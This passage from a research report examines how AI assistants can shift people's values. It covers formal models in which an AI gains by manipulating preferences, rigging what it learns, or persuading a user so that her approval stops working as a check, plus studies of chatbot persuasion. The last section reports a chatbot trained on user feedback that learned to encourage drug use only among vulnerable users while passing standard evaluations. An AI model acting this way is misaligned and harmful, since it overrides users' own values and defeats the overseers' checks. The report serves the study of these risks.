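The assistant's influence doubles the lag, and faster updating removes four-fifths of the increase. When conditions change at this speed, though, she loses only about 1 per cent from the doubled lag. If conditions changed ten times as fast, the same influence would cut the measure from 0.73 to 0.28. The argument against an outdated target therefore depends heavily on how quickly conditions change.

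Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden shocks, like those a new technology or an ecological crisis might cause. They moved E by 0.8 in a single step and measured how long the population took to regain 90 per cent of its earlier wellbeing. Recovery took longer when the assistants' pull was stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a more extreme test, they moved E by 1.5 at step 30. A population with α = 0.1 fell far behind but soon recovered, while one with α = 0.5 was still far behind when the simulation ended at step 150.

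The people who were left behind kept using their assistants. In the model, the probability that someone uses her assistant is exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between her values and its record of them, however well either fits the world. In the table's second row, d is 0.02, so she uses the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time even though her values and the record are both out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

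Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding the gap that remains. A gap of 0.5 would normally cut use to 29 per cent, but if flattery reduces the gap's effect by four-fifths, use is still 78 per cent.

The same researchers prove that the system always returns to equilibrium, so "trap" may be too strong a word for what happens after one shock. With the default settings, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps without AI influence, every 32 steps at α = 0.1 and every 89 at α = 0.5. The people who seemed stuck at step 150 were probably recovering slowly, which is still harmful if another shock comes before they catch up.

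The damage can also spread to institutions. In another version of the model, laws and customs follow people's values, so when people adapt slowly, the conditions they are adapting to also change more slowly. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, society moves half as fast as outside change when there is no AI influence and a third as fast with the default influence.

These results depend on two debatable assumptions: that every environment has a best set of values, and that moving towards it is good. But if a government begins to persecute a minority, the values that serve most people best may be ones that lead them to ignore the persecution. Under the model, people who resist would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that an assistant that kept people close to their older values might protect them from such a shift.

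The researchers also call α "alignment strength" but define it as how strongly the assistant influences the user. The finding that stronger alignment slows people down therefore follows largely from the definition. An assistant that carried out Alice's wishes exactly without influencing what she wants would have an α of zero. The researchers expect influence to come with close alignment because people trust an assistant that understands them. This is a plausible claim about people, but the equations can't test it.

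Under this definition, the assistant can only pull people towards their past, so the best it can do for their values is to have no effect on them. The model doesn't include an assistant that helps someone understand a new situation sooner, so it can't show whether that kind of influence would do more good than harm.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its pull on its user when she falls behind. In simulations this worked best when the assistant also updated its record faster, because otherwise the old record later pulled her back. But to know when to weaken its pull, the assistant would have to measure her distance from E, which requires some idea of which values suit the times. The researchers say that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signs.

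### Nine centuries of moral change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made an early attempt to build AI that can track moral change. They worried about value lock-in, in which values stop changing because AI keeps reinforcing the ones it first learned. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained one large and one small language model on each century's writing. These 18 models stand in for people of the past. To compare values across centuries, the researchers turn each model's answers to 5,104 moral questions into 19 numbers.

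An AI then moves through history one century at a time and faces three challenges. In Follow, it has to match the values of the century it has reached. In Predict, it has to approximate the values of later centuries without having seen them. In Coevolve, influence runs in both directions, because the AI learns from the stand-in for humans and the researchers train the stand-in on what the AI writes. The score in this challenge depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

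Some of the methods tested realign the AI to each new century, while others extend past trends into the future. On Predict, the best score, 31.7, went to a method that only realigned, and the best forecasting method scored 31.3. On Coevolve, forecasting scored slightly higher, 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers describe these results as exploratory. Nearly all the documents were in English, and the stand-ins reproduced historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

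Qiu and colleagues want to avoid building in their own view of moral progress, so Predict and Coevolve give an AI more credit the closer its values are to those of later centuries, whatever those values were. This rightly rewards an AI that anticipates the abolition of slavery, but if a century had become crueller than the one before, it would also have rewarded an AI that anticipated the cruelty.

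*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places ProgressGym in a growing body of work on alignment that adapts over time. That work also includes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge an AI by how well it satisfies several parties over a whole course of events, instead of at each step.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the feedback between a group of people and one AI that they all consult and that learns from all of them. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats her own. In the model, the group becomes confident in a false belief if the number of people, multiplied by how far the AI trusts each person and how far each person trusts the AI, is above 1. With 100 people, this happens if each side gives the other's stated confidence just over a tenth of its full weight.

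The same team looked for signs of this feedback in a year of real ChatGPT conversations. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less varied over time with GPT-4 and more varied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Variety turned downward after each of the three model updates they could examine. They treat this as early evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time. The range of ideas people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they value.

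### Following values and shaping them

The main objection to this case is that nearly all the gains come from an AI following changing values, which is a much smaller role than helping to shape them. Chan's robot follows a person as she finds out what she likes, and the most effective remedy in Tomašev's equations is an up-to-date record. A supporter of assistance games could accept both results, let θ change, keep the AI's influence small and still reject Zeng's proposal that humans and AI work out new values together.

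ProgressGym (Qiu et al.) argues that keeping up with prevailing values isn't enough, because an AI that does only that tends to reinforce them. An AI that perfectly followed majority opinion in a slave-owning society would have helped to run its plantations. This is a good argument against following the majority, but a weaker one against assistants that each follow one person. Some of those assistants would have worked for abolitionists, though probably far more would have worked for people who profited from slavery.

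A better reply is that education and therapy often aim to change what people want. A music teacher who followed her pupils' tastes would play them the songs they already knew. They come to her to learn to hear things in music that they can't yet hear, and until they have changed, she has no new preference to follow. Similarly, a therapist who went along with every wish of a patient with an addiction would fail him.

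The example of addiction gives only limited support for shaping values, because a patient who craves a drink usually already wishes he didn't. *Constructive Alignment* separates passing wants from lasting commitments and values, and on that view the therapist changes a want to serve a value the patient already holds. An assistance game could represent this by including his wish to stop drinking in θ. The music pupil and a child who is learning to be fair are harder to represent this way, since neither can say beforehand what they will come to care about. A helper who only followed their current wants would serve them poorly.

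Even these cases support something narrower than super co-alignment. A good teacher changes her pupils for their own sake, and we would be suspicious of a therapist whose patients all came to care more about therapists' welfare. Under Zeng's proposal, people would revise their values partly for the benefit of AI. The comparison with teaching can't justify that part, which needs a separate argument that AI systems have interests of their own.

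## Why could an AI profit from changing what people want?

An AI rewarded for satisfying people can have a reason to change what they want, because some wants are easier to satisfy than others. A good teacher also changes what her pupils care about, but she does it for their benefit.

Carroll and colleagues trace this worry to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies typically reward these algorithms for clicks, and Russell argues that they will learn to make people's clicking more predictable, rather than simply adapting to what people like. Suppose a moderate reader clicks on half of the political stories she sees, while a committed partisan clicks on nine in ten of the stories that favour her side. The algorithm gets more clicks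 if it turns the moderate into a partisan of either side. Russell is a leading advocate of assistance games, yet he lists among their unsolved problems how to ensure that an AI gains nothing by giving people preferences it can satisfy more easily.

An AI can have an incentive to change what people want without any engineer intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) says, roughly, that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward the system receives in training. If that reward is a sum over many steps, an early action can raise the total by making later rewards easier to get. Changing what the user wants is one such action.

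### A model with movable values

The model that Carroll and colleagues use for this is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It contains the possible states of the world, the AI's possible actions, the possible values of θ, and one reward function for each θ. It differs from an assistance game mainly in its transition function, which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together:

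T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s and θ describe the present, a is the AI's action, and s′ and θ′ describe what comes next. The human makes no moves in this model. She is someone the AI affects, and her θ determines how she would judge what it does.

Each θ assigns a value to every step, including steps when Alice has a different θ. While dieting in January, Alice has an opinion about the burger she will eat in March, and in March she has an opinion about January's salads. If no single policy is best under every θ she could come to have, the model doesn't determine which policy is best, so somebody has to decide which θ counts at each step.

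This decision remains even if we treat θ as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. As Carroll and colleagues point out, we must still choose which θ to use to evaluate each step. The most natural reading is to evaluate each moment by the values the person has at that moment, but there are other options.

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it makes θ develop differently than it would if the AI did nothing. If even one of the best policies leaves θ's development alone, there is no incentive. The definition includes side effects, so an AI can have an influence incentive even when the change in θ does not itself raise its score.

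### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he believes them at the next step; otherwise, he has his ordinary views then. With his ordinary views, Bob gives 10 points to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them. As a believer, he gives −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them.

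Suppose Bob's values at each moment determine the score for that moment. The first exposure scores −100, because he still has his ordinary views, and every later one scores 100. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

while leaving him alone scores 10H. Over two steps, exposure loses by 0 to 20. Over three, it wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with every further step. So exposure pays over any horizon longer than two steps. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement score people in much this way, since they count each click when it happens.

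If Bob objected more strongly, exposure would still raise the total score, but only over a longer horizon. Even if the first exposure scored −10,000, a horizon of 113 steps would be enough. Bob could make his objection grow with the horizon, but Bob the believer could then raise his own scores too, and Carroll and colleagues see no end to this escalation.

Concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off as a believer assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, so that 100 points from one can make up for −100 from the other. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense, and a second example in the paper shows what can go wrong if a designer makes them anyway. In this example, a person wants the AI to do nothing, both before and after it influences her. Before the influence, she gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences her. Afterwards, she gives 25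 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing her on every step but the last scores 185. The AI therefore overrides a wish she has throughout, because the influenced version of her, like the easily satisfied person Russell warned about, gives higher marks to everything.

### Scoring by the last values or the first

The problem gets worse if the designer instead lets Bob judge the whole experience at the end, on the grounds that people often see things more clearly in hindsight. The first exposure now also scores 100, because Bob judges it as a believer, so exposure scores higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

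Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for chatbots resembles this kind of scoring, though the comparison requires some simplification. People rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a higher rating by changing the rater's mind as she reads, whether through good reasons, flattery or an air of authority.

Scoring by Bob's initial values stops his later beliefs from adding to the score, but it can lock him into the views he starts with. If he starts with ordinary views, the AI scores best by never showing him conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the AI learns his values, it scores best by always showing them, even though he would return to ordinary views if it stopped. If he somehow recovered anyway, the AI would still score best by converting him again, against his wishes at the time. Learning his values again every month might not help, because a believer would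 keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

The totals below are for ten steps.

| Whose values set the score | Bob's views at the start | Never showing conspiracy theories | Always showing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Ordinary | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | Ordinary | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob's at the start | Ordinary | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the start | Believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |

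Lock-in can also happen in less extreme cases than conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Tomašev and colleagues observe that personalised assistants can make the same mistake when they aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer.

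Judging an AI by a person's initial values can also reward it for moving the person away from those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it. Judged by his initial values, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there. He would give each step of that life −10 points at the time, but the assistant's score would be the same however low he rated it.

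The assistant's score depends only on the life Derek leads, not on his change of heart. His values change because the assistant pushes him into that life. So preventing an AI from profiting directly from new values isn't enough to stop it from changing what people want.

Carroll and colleagues call the result for Derek undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. Some people would say the assistant did right by him, since it helped him achieve his greatest ambition. If Carroll and colleagues are right about both men, none of these ways of scoring the assistant is reliable. If it is scored by the values of the moment, it leaves Derek alone but converts Bob. If it is scored by initial values, it protects Bob, provided he starts with his ordinary views, but makes Derek miserable. If it is scored by final values, it fails them both. The paper's remaining objectives all have faults too, since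 they can still reward unwanted influence or leave the AI able to do very little.

### Why a short-sighted AI is not enough

Bob's case illustrates a more general theorem about a person with two possible values of θ, where one particular action by the AI permanently moves her from the first to the second. The setting is finite and deterministic. Suppose the values she holds at each step determine the score for that step, and the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average the AI could achieve without ever changing her. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes her, because the score lost in getting her there is fixed while the gain grows with every step. Bob doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he recovers when the exposure stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

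Long horizons cause the trouble here, so one remedy is to make the AI look only a step or two ahead. This works for Bob, and it rules out any influence that takes many steps to achieve. But some influence increases the AI's reward immediately and does its damage later, and a short-sighted AI can't take that damage into account.

The paper's example is clickbait. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trusting reader gives 6 points to a news story and 10 to clickbait, but clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she then gives everything she sees 1 point. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait scores 10 + 9 = 19, while showing news nine times and then clickbait once scores 54 + 10 = 64. A system that plans over all ten steps therefore keeps her trust until the last step, when it shows her clickbait.

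Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that looks far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to plan how to build up an addictive habit in users. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan this, because it takes many steps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks, because one that chooses a single item at a time isn't necessarily short-sighted. Suppose a recommender chooses only the next video, but chooses the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Its predictions come from sessions run by earlier versions of itself. Each round of retraining improves on the previous version's choices, and if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving as if it had planned the whole session. Carroll and colleagues, who make this argument, add that accurate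 predictions are hard to obtain and that audiences keep changing, so real systems may not get that far.

Short-sightedness would also make many assistants less useful. A maths tutor that plans only one exercise ahead would have no reason to set a hard one whose benefits appear next week.

### What happens to deference

In an assistance game, the robot's uncertainty about θ gives it a reason to ask people what they want. This protects them because the robot can't choose their answer or steer what they want. If the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants her booking cancelled, asking her may raise or lower that estimate, but the possible results, weighted by their probability, must average 60 per cent.

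Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that can influence what they learn. In their example, a child can't decide between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. Success is easier in banking, which scores 10, while medicine scores 1. If the parents agree, the child will learn the same answer from either one and can't change it. But if the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother if the aim is to get the highest score.

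Armstrong and colleagues call the second kind of learning riggable. Learning is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, as in an assistance game with a fixed θ. If the robot's actions can change θ, this condition no longer holds, however uncertain the robot is about θ.

An agent that can rig its learning will even accept a guaranteed loss to do so. Suppose the child loses 5 points by asking the mother, whichever career follows. A future banker and a future doctor would both do better to ask the father and avoid the loss. The child still asks the mother, because that yields 10 − 5 = 5 points, while asking the father yields 1.

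An AI could profit from changing people's goals even if it were required to leave the odds of each goal unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. It still has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so it meets the requirement. But it now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, an AI that converted equal numbers of people in opposite directions could change many minds while leaving a society's average opinions the same.

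The off-switch game shows how the ability to change what people want affects an AI's deference. There was a 0.6 probability that cancelling Alice's restaurant booking was worth 10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that the dinner was for a friend's birthday, which made cancelling worth −20. Proposing the cancellation and waiting for her answer had an expected value of 6, because she would refuse if it was for the birthday.

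Now suppose the assistant can talk to her first, and can make her care so little about the birthday that she would rate cancelling that dinner at 10 too. If her values after the conversation set the score, waiting for her answer is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10,

and she never presses the switch. The assistant still asks permission, but she says yes in both cases, so her answer tells it nothing. It would score the same 10 by cancelling without asking. By the values Alice had before the conversation, the result is worth −2 to her instead of 6.

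If persuasion works with probability r, waiting is worth 6 + 4r, so even a small chance of success makes trying worthwhile if trying has no downside. The possible gain also depends on the assistant's uncertainty, which gives it a reason to persuade Alice as well as a reason to leave its switch alone. If it were 95 per cent sure that she wanted the booking cancelled, successful persuasion would raise the value of waiting only from 9.5 to 10.

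None of this contradicts the original theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "crucial" that the human decides according to what each option is worth to her, and Alice does. But the theorem assumes that this worth is settled before the robot does anything, and here it isn't. The model also has the two meet only once, which leaves little room for persuasion. People use some assistants every day, but *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated encounters to future work.

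An assistant that changes its user's goal can raise its score without ever telling her anything false. Laidlaw and colleagues argued that an assistant in an assistance game gains nothing by fooling its user, because its score depends on her real goal, but that holds only for lies that leave the goal unchanged. *Constructive Alignment* makes a similar point about alignment in general. If satisfying people's expressed preferences is the only test, that test can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

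A designer could score the assistant by the values Alice had before the conversation. Persuading her to want something else would then score −2, while asking her would score 6, so the assistant would have no incentive to change her values. I think this is right for a single booking. Over ten years, though, it would bring back the problems of Charlie and Derek.

These results show which strategies score well, but not how often real systems find them. Carroll and colleagues describe their own examples as proofs that each objective can fail. An assistant that can't persuade anyone gains nothing from an objective that rewards persuasion, but the danger grows as systems get better at persuading people.

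### If agreement is the goal

Under super co-alignment, humans and AI are both supposed to change their values until they share them. Zeng and colleagues give no formula for measuring success, but a developer would need one to train a system this way. The simplest formula would reward only agreement. The following calculation is this report's own, and none of the authors cited here proposes the objective it uses.

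Put the human's values and the AI's values on a line, a distance D apart. The human moves a distance h and the AI moves a distance a, and they must meet, so h + a = D. Suppose that the cost of moving either one grows with the square of the distance, and that moving the human costs a third as much as moving the AI. The cheapest way to reach agreement minimises

h² + 3a²,

which gives h = 3a. The human makes three-quarters of the move.

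If the human and the AI start 8 units apart, the human moves 6 and the AI moves 2, at a total cost of 36 + 12 = 48. Meeting halfway would cost 16 + 48 = 64, and moving only the AI would cost 192. If costs grew in proportion to distance instead of its square, the human would make the whole move. The split doesn't depend on whose values were better at the start. For the AI to make three-quarters of the move with squared costs, the designers would have to multiply the cost of changing the human by nine.

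Zeng expects the opposite, that AI will adapt more easily than human minds. If moving the human were three times as hard as moving the AI, the AI would make three-quarters of the move. Which is realistic probably depends on the timescale. Developers can retrain a model in months, while a culture's values may take generations to change. But a model usually isn't retrained within a single conversation, so only the person's values can change.

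Zeng and colleagues recognize part of the danger. In a 2025 paper, they warn that an AI that is good at inferring people's mental states could escape oversight through "deception, concealment, and persuasive manipulation", and they call for firm red lines and real-time human supervision. But they also want the automated oversight system to correct the "strategic and inductive biases" of the humans involved. People do have biases, and an AI that pointed them out could be very useful. If success were measured by how little disagreement remained, however, talking people out of a view by calling it a bias would score as well as correcting the AI, and by the figures above it could be easier.

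## How much do AI systems change people's values today?

An AI can score well by changing what people want, but this doesn't show how much people's values change in practice. Experiments and records of chatbot use now provide some evidence on whether an AI can change values when someone tells it to, whether it does so when nobody intends it, and whether training rewards it for doing so.

Much of the research measures changes in beliefs and attitudes rather than values. If Alice's assistant convinces her that burgers don't harm the heart, it has changed a belief. If it talks her into supporting a tax on sugary drinks, it has changed an attitude, meaning her view for or against one particular thing. It has changed a value only if health comes to matter less to her in general. The evidence is better for changes in beliefs and attitudes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai,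 2026) reviews earlier studies in which conversations with language models durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in which writing with a biased assistant moved people's attitudes towards its side of a debate. Most of those who wrote with the assistant didn't notice its influence, and warnings didn't protect them from it.

In an experiment, a control group can serve as the do-nothing baseline because it shows, at least on average, what similar people would have answered anyway. How much we can conclude depends on what the control group did instead.

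### When someone tells the chatbot to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Forty-seven participants rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

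If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for instance by asking about the pressure the person was under or whether the harm could be put right. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot stressed foreseeable harm and the people affected. At exactly 5, it chose between these directions at random. It was instructed to use questions and comparisons and never to reveal its aim.

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
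|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shifts were large by the usual standards of psychology, with a Cohen's d of about 1.6 towards strictness and 0.8 towards leniency. In a stricter comparison, ratings didn't change during the session for acts that people hadn't discussed but had first rated similarly high or low.

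The two-week result is less secure, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Someone who gives an unusually harsh rating one day will tend to give a more ordinary one later, even if nobody persuades her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and here it looks just like persuasion. It did happen in this study, as ratings had also fallen by the follow-up for undiscussed acts that people had first rated above 5. Teng and colleagues point out that ratings of the discussed acts held steady over the same two weeks. That suggests those ratings didn't revert, but it also means that the gap between discussed and undiscussed acts was narrowing. Their check treats the five minutes and the two weeks separately. A better test would compare the whole change from first rating to follow-up between discussed and undiscussed acts that started with similar ratings.

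The overall measure of persuasion has a related problem. A drop in rating from 7 to 6 counts as +1/7 for a discussed act, because the chatbot was arguing for leniency, but as −1/7 for an undiscussed one. Drift towards the middle of the scale therefore always raises the score for discussed acts, while for undiscussed acts the rises and falls tend to cancel out. At follow-up the scores were 0.158 for discussed acts and 0.030 for undiscussed ones, a barely significant difference (p = 0.043), and some of it would probably have appeared without any persuasion.

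Despite the paper's title, ratings of eight acts are closer to attitudes than to values. Some of the change may have been in beliefs. A participant who hears about the pressures a manager might face may picture a different case and judge it by the same standard as before, so her general views on nepotism could be unchanged. The chatbot also had only a small effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, and the overall difference had disappeared two weeks later, although the chatbot's instructions never mentioned punishment.

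The participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people can notice such an attempt and still like the speaker. Because the comparison chats were about unrelated topics, it is also unclear how much of the immediate shift came from the chatbot's steering and how much from spending five minutes thinking about the act. A third group, who discussed the acts with a chatbot that didn't steer them either way, would have helped to separate these two effects.

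### When nobody is trying to persuade

Rahman and colleagues gave a chatbot no direction and measured values more directly. They preregistered their study, committing to a plan before they collected data. Two hundred US adults each read three real dilemmas, wrote advice on each, and answered a questionnaire about values after each piece of advice. One dilemma came from a man who had been offered a better job in another city, but whose partner likes the city where they live.

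Only the second dilemma involved AI. Fifty people each discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and another fifty read a fixed text that the same three models had helped to write. Each chatbot had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommends an action or settles the dilemma, and the instructions did not name any values.

The questionnaire describes people with various aims and asks how similar the participant is to each, from 1 to 6. It groups the answers into four broad values from Schwartz's theory: openness to change (O), self-enhancement (E), which includes achievement and power, conservation (C), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T), which includes concern for others. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, because someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who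 answers 3 to everything. They then calculated a score for personal as opposed to social focus,

(4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10,

where the weights are the numbers of questions about each value. A positive score means that personal aims come first.

All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the second dilemma, scores had risen more among people who had talked with a chatbot than among those who had read the text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These differences equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as psychologists get when they try to change people's stated priorities. In the last stage, which took about six minutes, everyone handled a third dilemma without AI. Afterwards, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant.

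Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. People didn't report caring much less about others. Their relative score for self-transcendence fell mainly because they rated other values higher, which raised the average that the researchers subtracted from each rating.

The differences also vanished partly because the score of the control group, which had only read a text, rose. Between the second and third questionnaires, it rose by 0.11 while the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27, so the control group's rise accounts for about a third of the closing of the gap. The chatbot users had still not fully returned to their starting scores, but they were by then no further from them than the control group was.

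The cause of the shift is less clear. The chat took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time spent thinking may have contributed. No group talked to a human partner, so the study can't show whether a conversation with a person would have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on the individualistic outlook that other studies have found in AI models' answers. This fits the finding that three companies' models moved people in almost the same direction. But although participants reused words and ideas from their chats, those who reused more didn't shift more. People's ratings of their chatbot were also unrelated to how much they shifted, so asking users whether they like an assistant won't reveal whether it is changing their priorities.

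A shift that lasts only minutes can still matter if people make decisions in that time. If an assistant discusses a choice with Alice and then asks for her approval, it is probably asking when its effect on her is strongest. In the off-switch game, her approval protects her because it reflects what she wanted all along.

### Why one shift lasted and the other faded

The two experiments differ in too many ways for their results to conflict. Teng's participants rated the same eight acts each time, so they could remember and repeat an argument or their last answer. Rahman's participants answered different questions each time, after a different dilemma, so a shift would show up in the third questionnaire only if it carried over from one person's problem to another's.

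The two kinds of conversation also worked differently. A persuasive chatbot gives reasons about a particular act, and these come back to mind when the person sees that act again. A thinking partner draws attention to some considerations without arguing for them. Rahman and colleagues explain their result with a familiar finding from social psychology, that recently activated ideas influence the next judgment and then fade. On this view, the chat changed which values were active while people wrote their advice, but not how they ranked their values in the long term, which usually changes over years.

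A short intervention can still have a lasting effect on values. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment, well before modern chatbots, in which a 30-minute exercise meant to make people care more about others still had an effect four weeks later. Whether an intervention deliberately targets a value may therefore matter more for how long the change lasts than whether the change is to a value or an attitude. The result also weakens Teng's suggestion that persuasion by AI may last longer than influence from other people. That suggestion is based on a study in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days, but Teng's own experiment had no human persuader.

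Regression to the mean could also explain part of the contrast, because it would make Teng's effect look more durable than it was. A single experiment could separate most of these explanations by using both kinds of chatbot and measuring people's general values and their ratings of particular acts, the same day and again weeks later.

### Value judgments in real conversations

Laboratory studies show what a conversation can do, but not how often people have such conversations. *Who's in Charge?* searched for them in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One model filtered out the 93 per cent of conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as technical requests, and a stronger model graded the rest. This meant that no researcher had to read the conversations.

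The study mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person valued beforehand. For value judgments, this means that a user hands moral questions over to the AI and the AI answers them. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

| Level | What happens in the conversation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
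| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically puts the AI's moral judgment above their own | About 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2 per cent of conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 severe cases among them at this rate. Severe potential for distorting beliefs was more common, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

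The grading rules distinguish distortion from moral learning by who does the reasoning. If a user asks what a good person would do for a friend in an abusive relationship, the AI asks the user what worries her most, and she works out an answer over ten messages, that counts as no distortion. If a user says once that his parents want him to study engineering and he wants to study art, and the AI tells him that his parents are right and he should obey them, that single confident answer counts as moderate distortion. Asking the AI more than 40 times whether one is a good person counts as severe distortion.

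The rules also distinguish facts from values. "You're burned out" is a factual claim, so it counts as potential distortion of beliefs if the AI says it with too much confidence. "You deserve better" is a value judgment, and saying it doesn't count as distorting the user's values if the AI is only agreeing with a judgment she has already made. Pushback from the user counts as a good sign.

These rules would miss the effect that Rahman and colleagues found. Their chatbots asked questions, gave no verdicts and left the decision to the user, which counts as harmless under the rules, yet people's priorities changed. The rules could also flag someone who asks an AI for moral verdicts all day but keeps the same values. The rates measure how often people invite an AI to judge for them, which is different from how often their values change.

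These figures are also approximate. When the researchers compared the grading model with a person on 350 ratings of 50 conversations, they agreed exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. That level of agreement is reasonable for spotting broad patterns, but when an event is as rare as 1 in 2,100, a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would change the figure a lot.

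The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, for example when users sent a message that Claude had drafted and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". They found no signs of distorted value judgments, but their method could detect these only if the user recognised the distortion and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values have changed may see nothing to regret, like Bob once he believes the conspiracy theories.

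In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In this set the grading model did flag some cases in which a user's value judgments seemed to have been distorted, and their ratings were well below average. But the model often flagged these cases because the user expressed regret, so the low ratings are less informative than they seem. People who had taken on false beliefs, and mostly didn't regret it, still gave their conversations above-average ratings.

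In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion of any kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but users may have grown more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

### Whether training rewards it

If people give a thumbs-up to an AI that makes judgments for them, a company that trains on those ratings may make the AI do so more often. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, as the chatbot. In each round, it talked with users played by another language model, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like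 the approved ones before the next round.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a destructive urge, such as to take drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged it. When only 2 per cent of users did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Many of these users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, because the chatbot misbehaved only with the few users it targeted.

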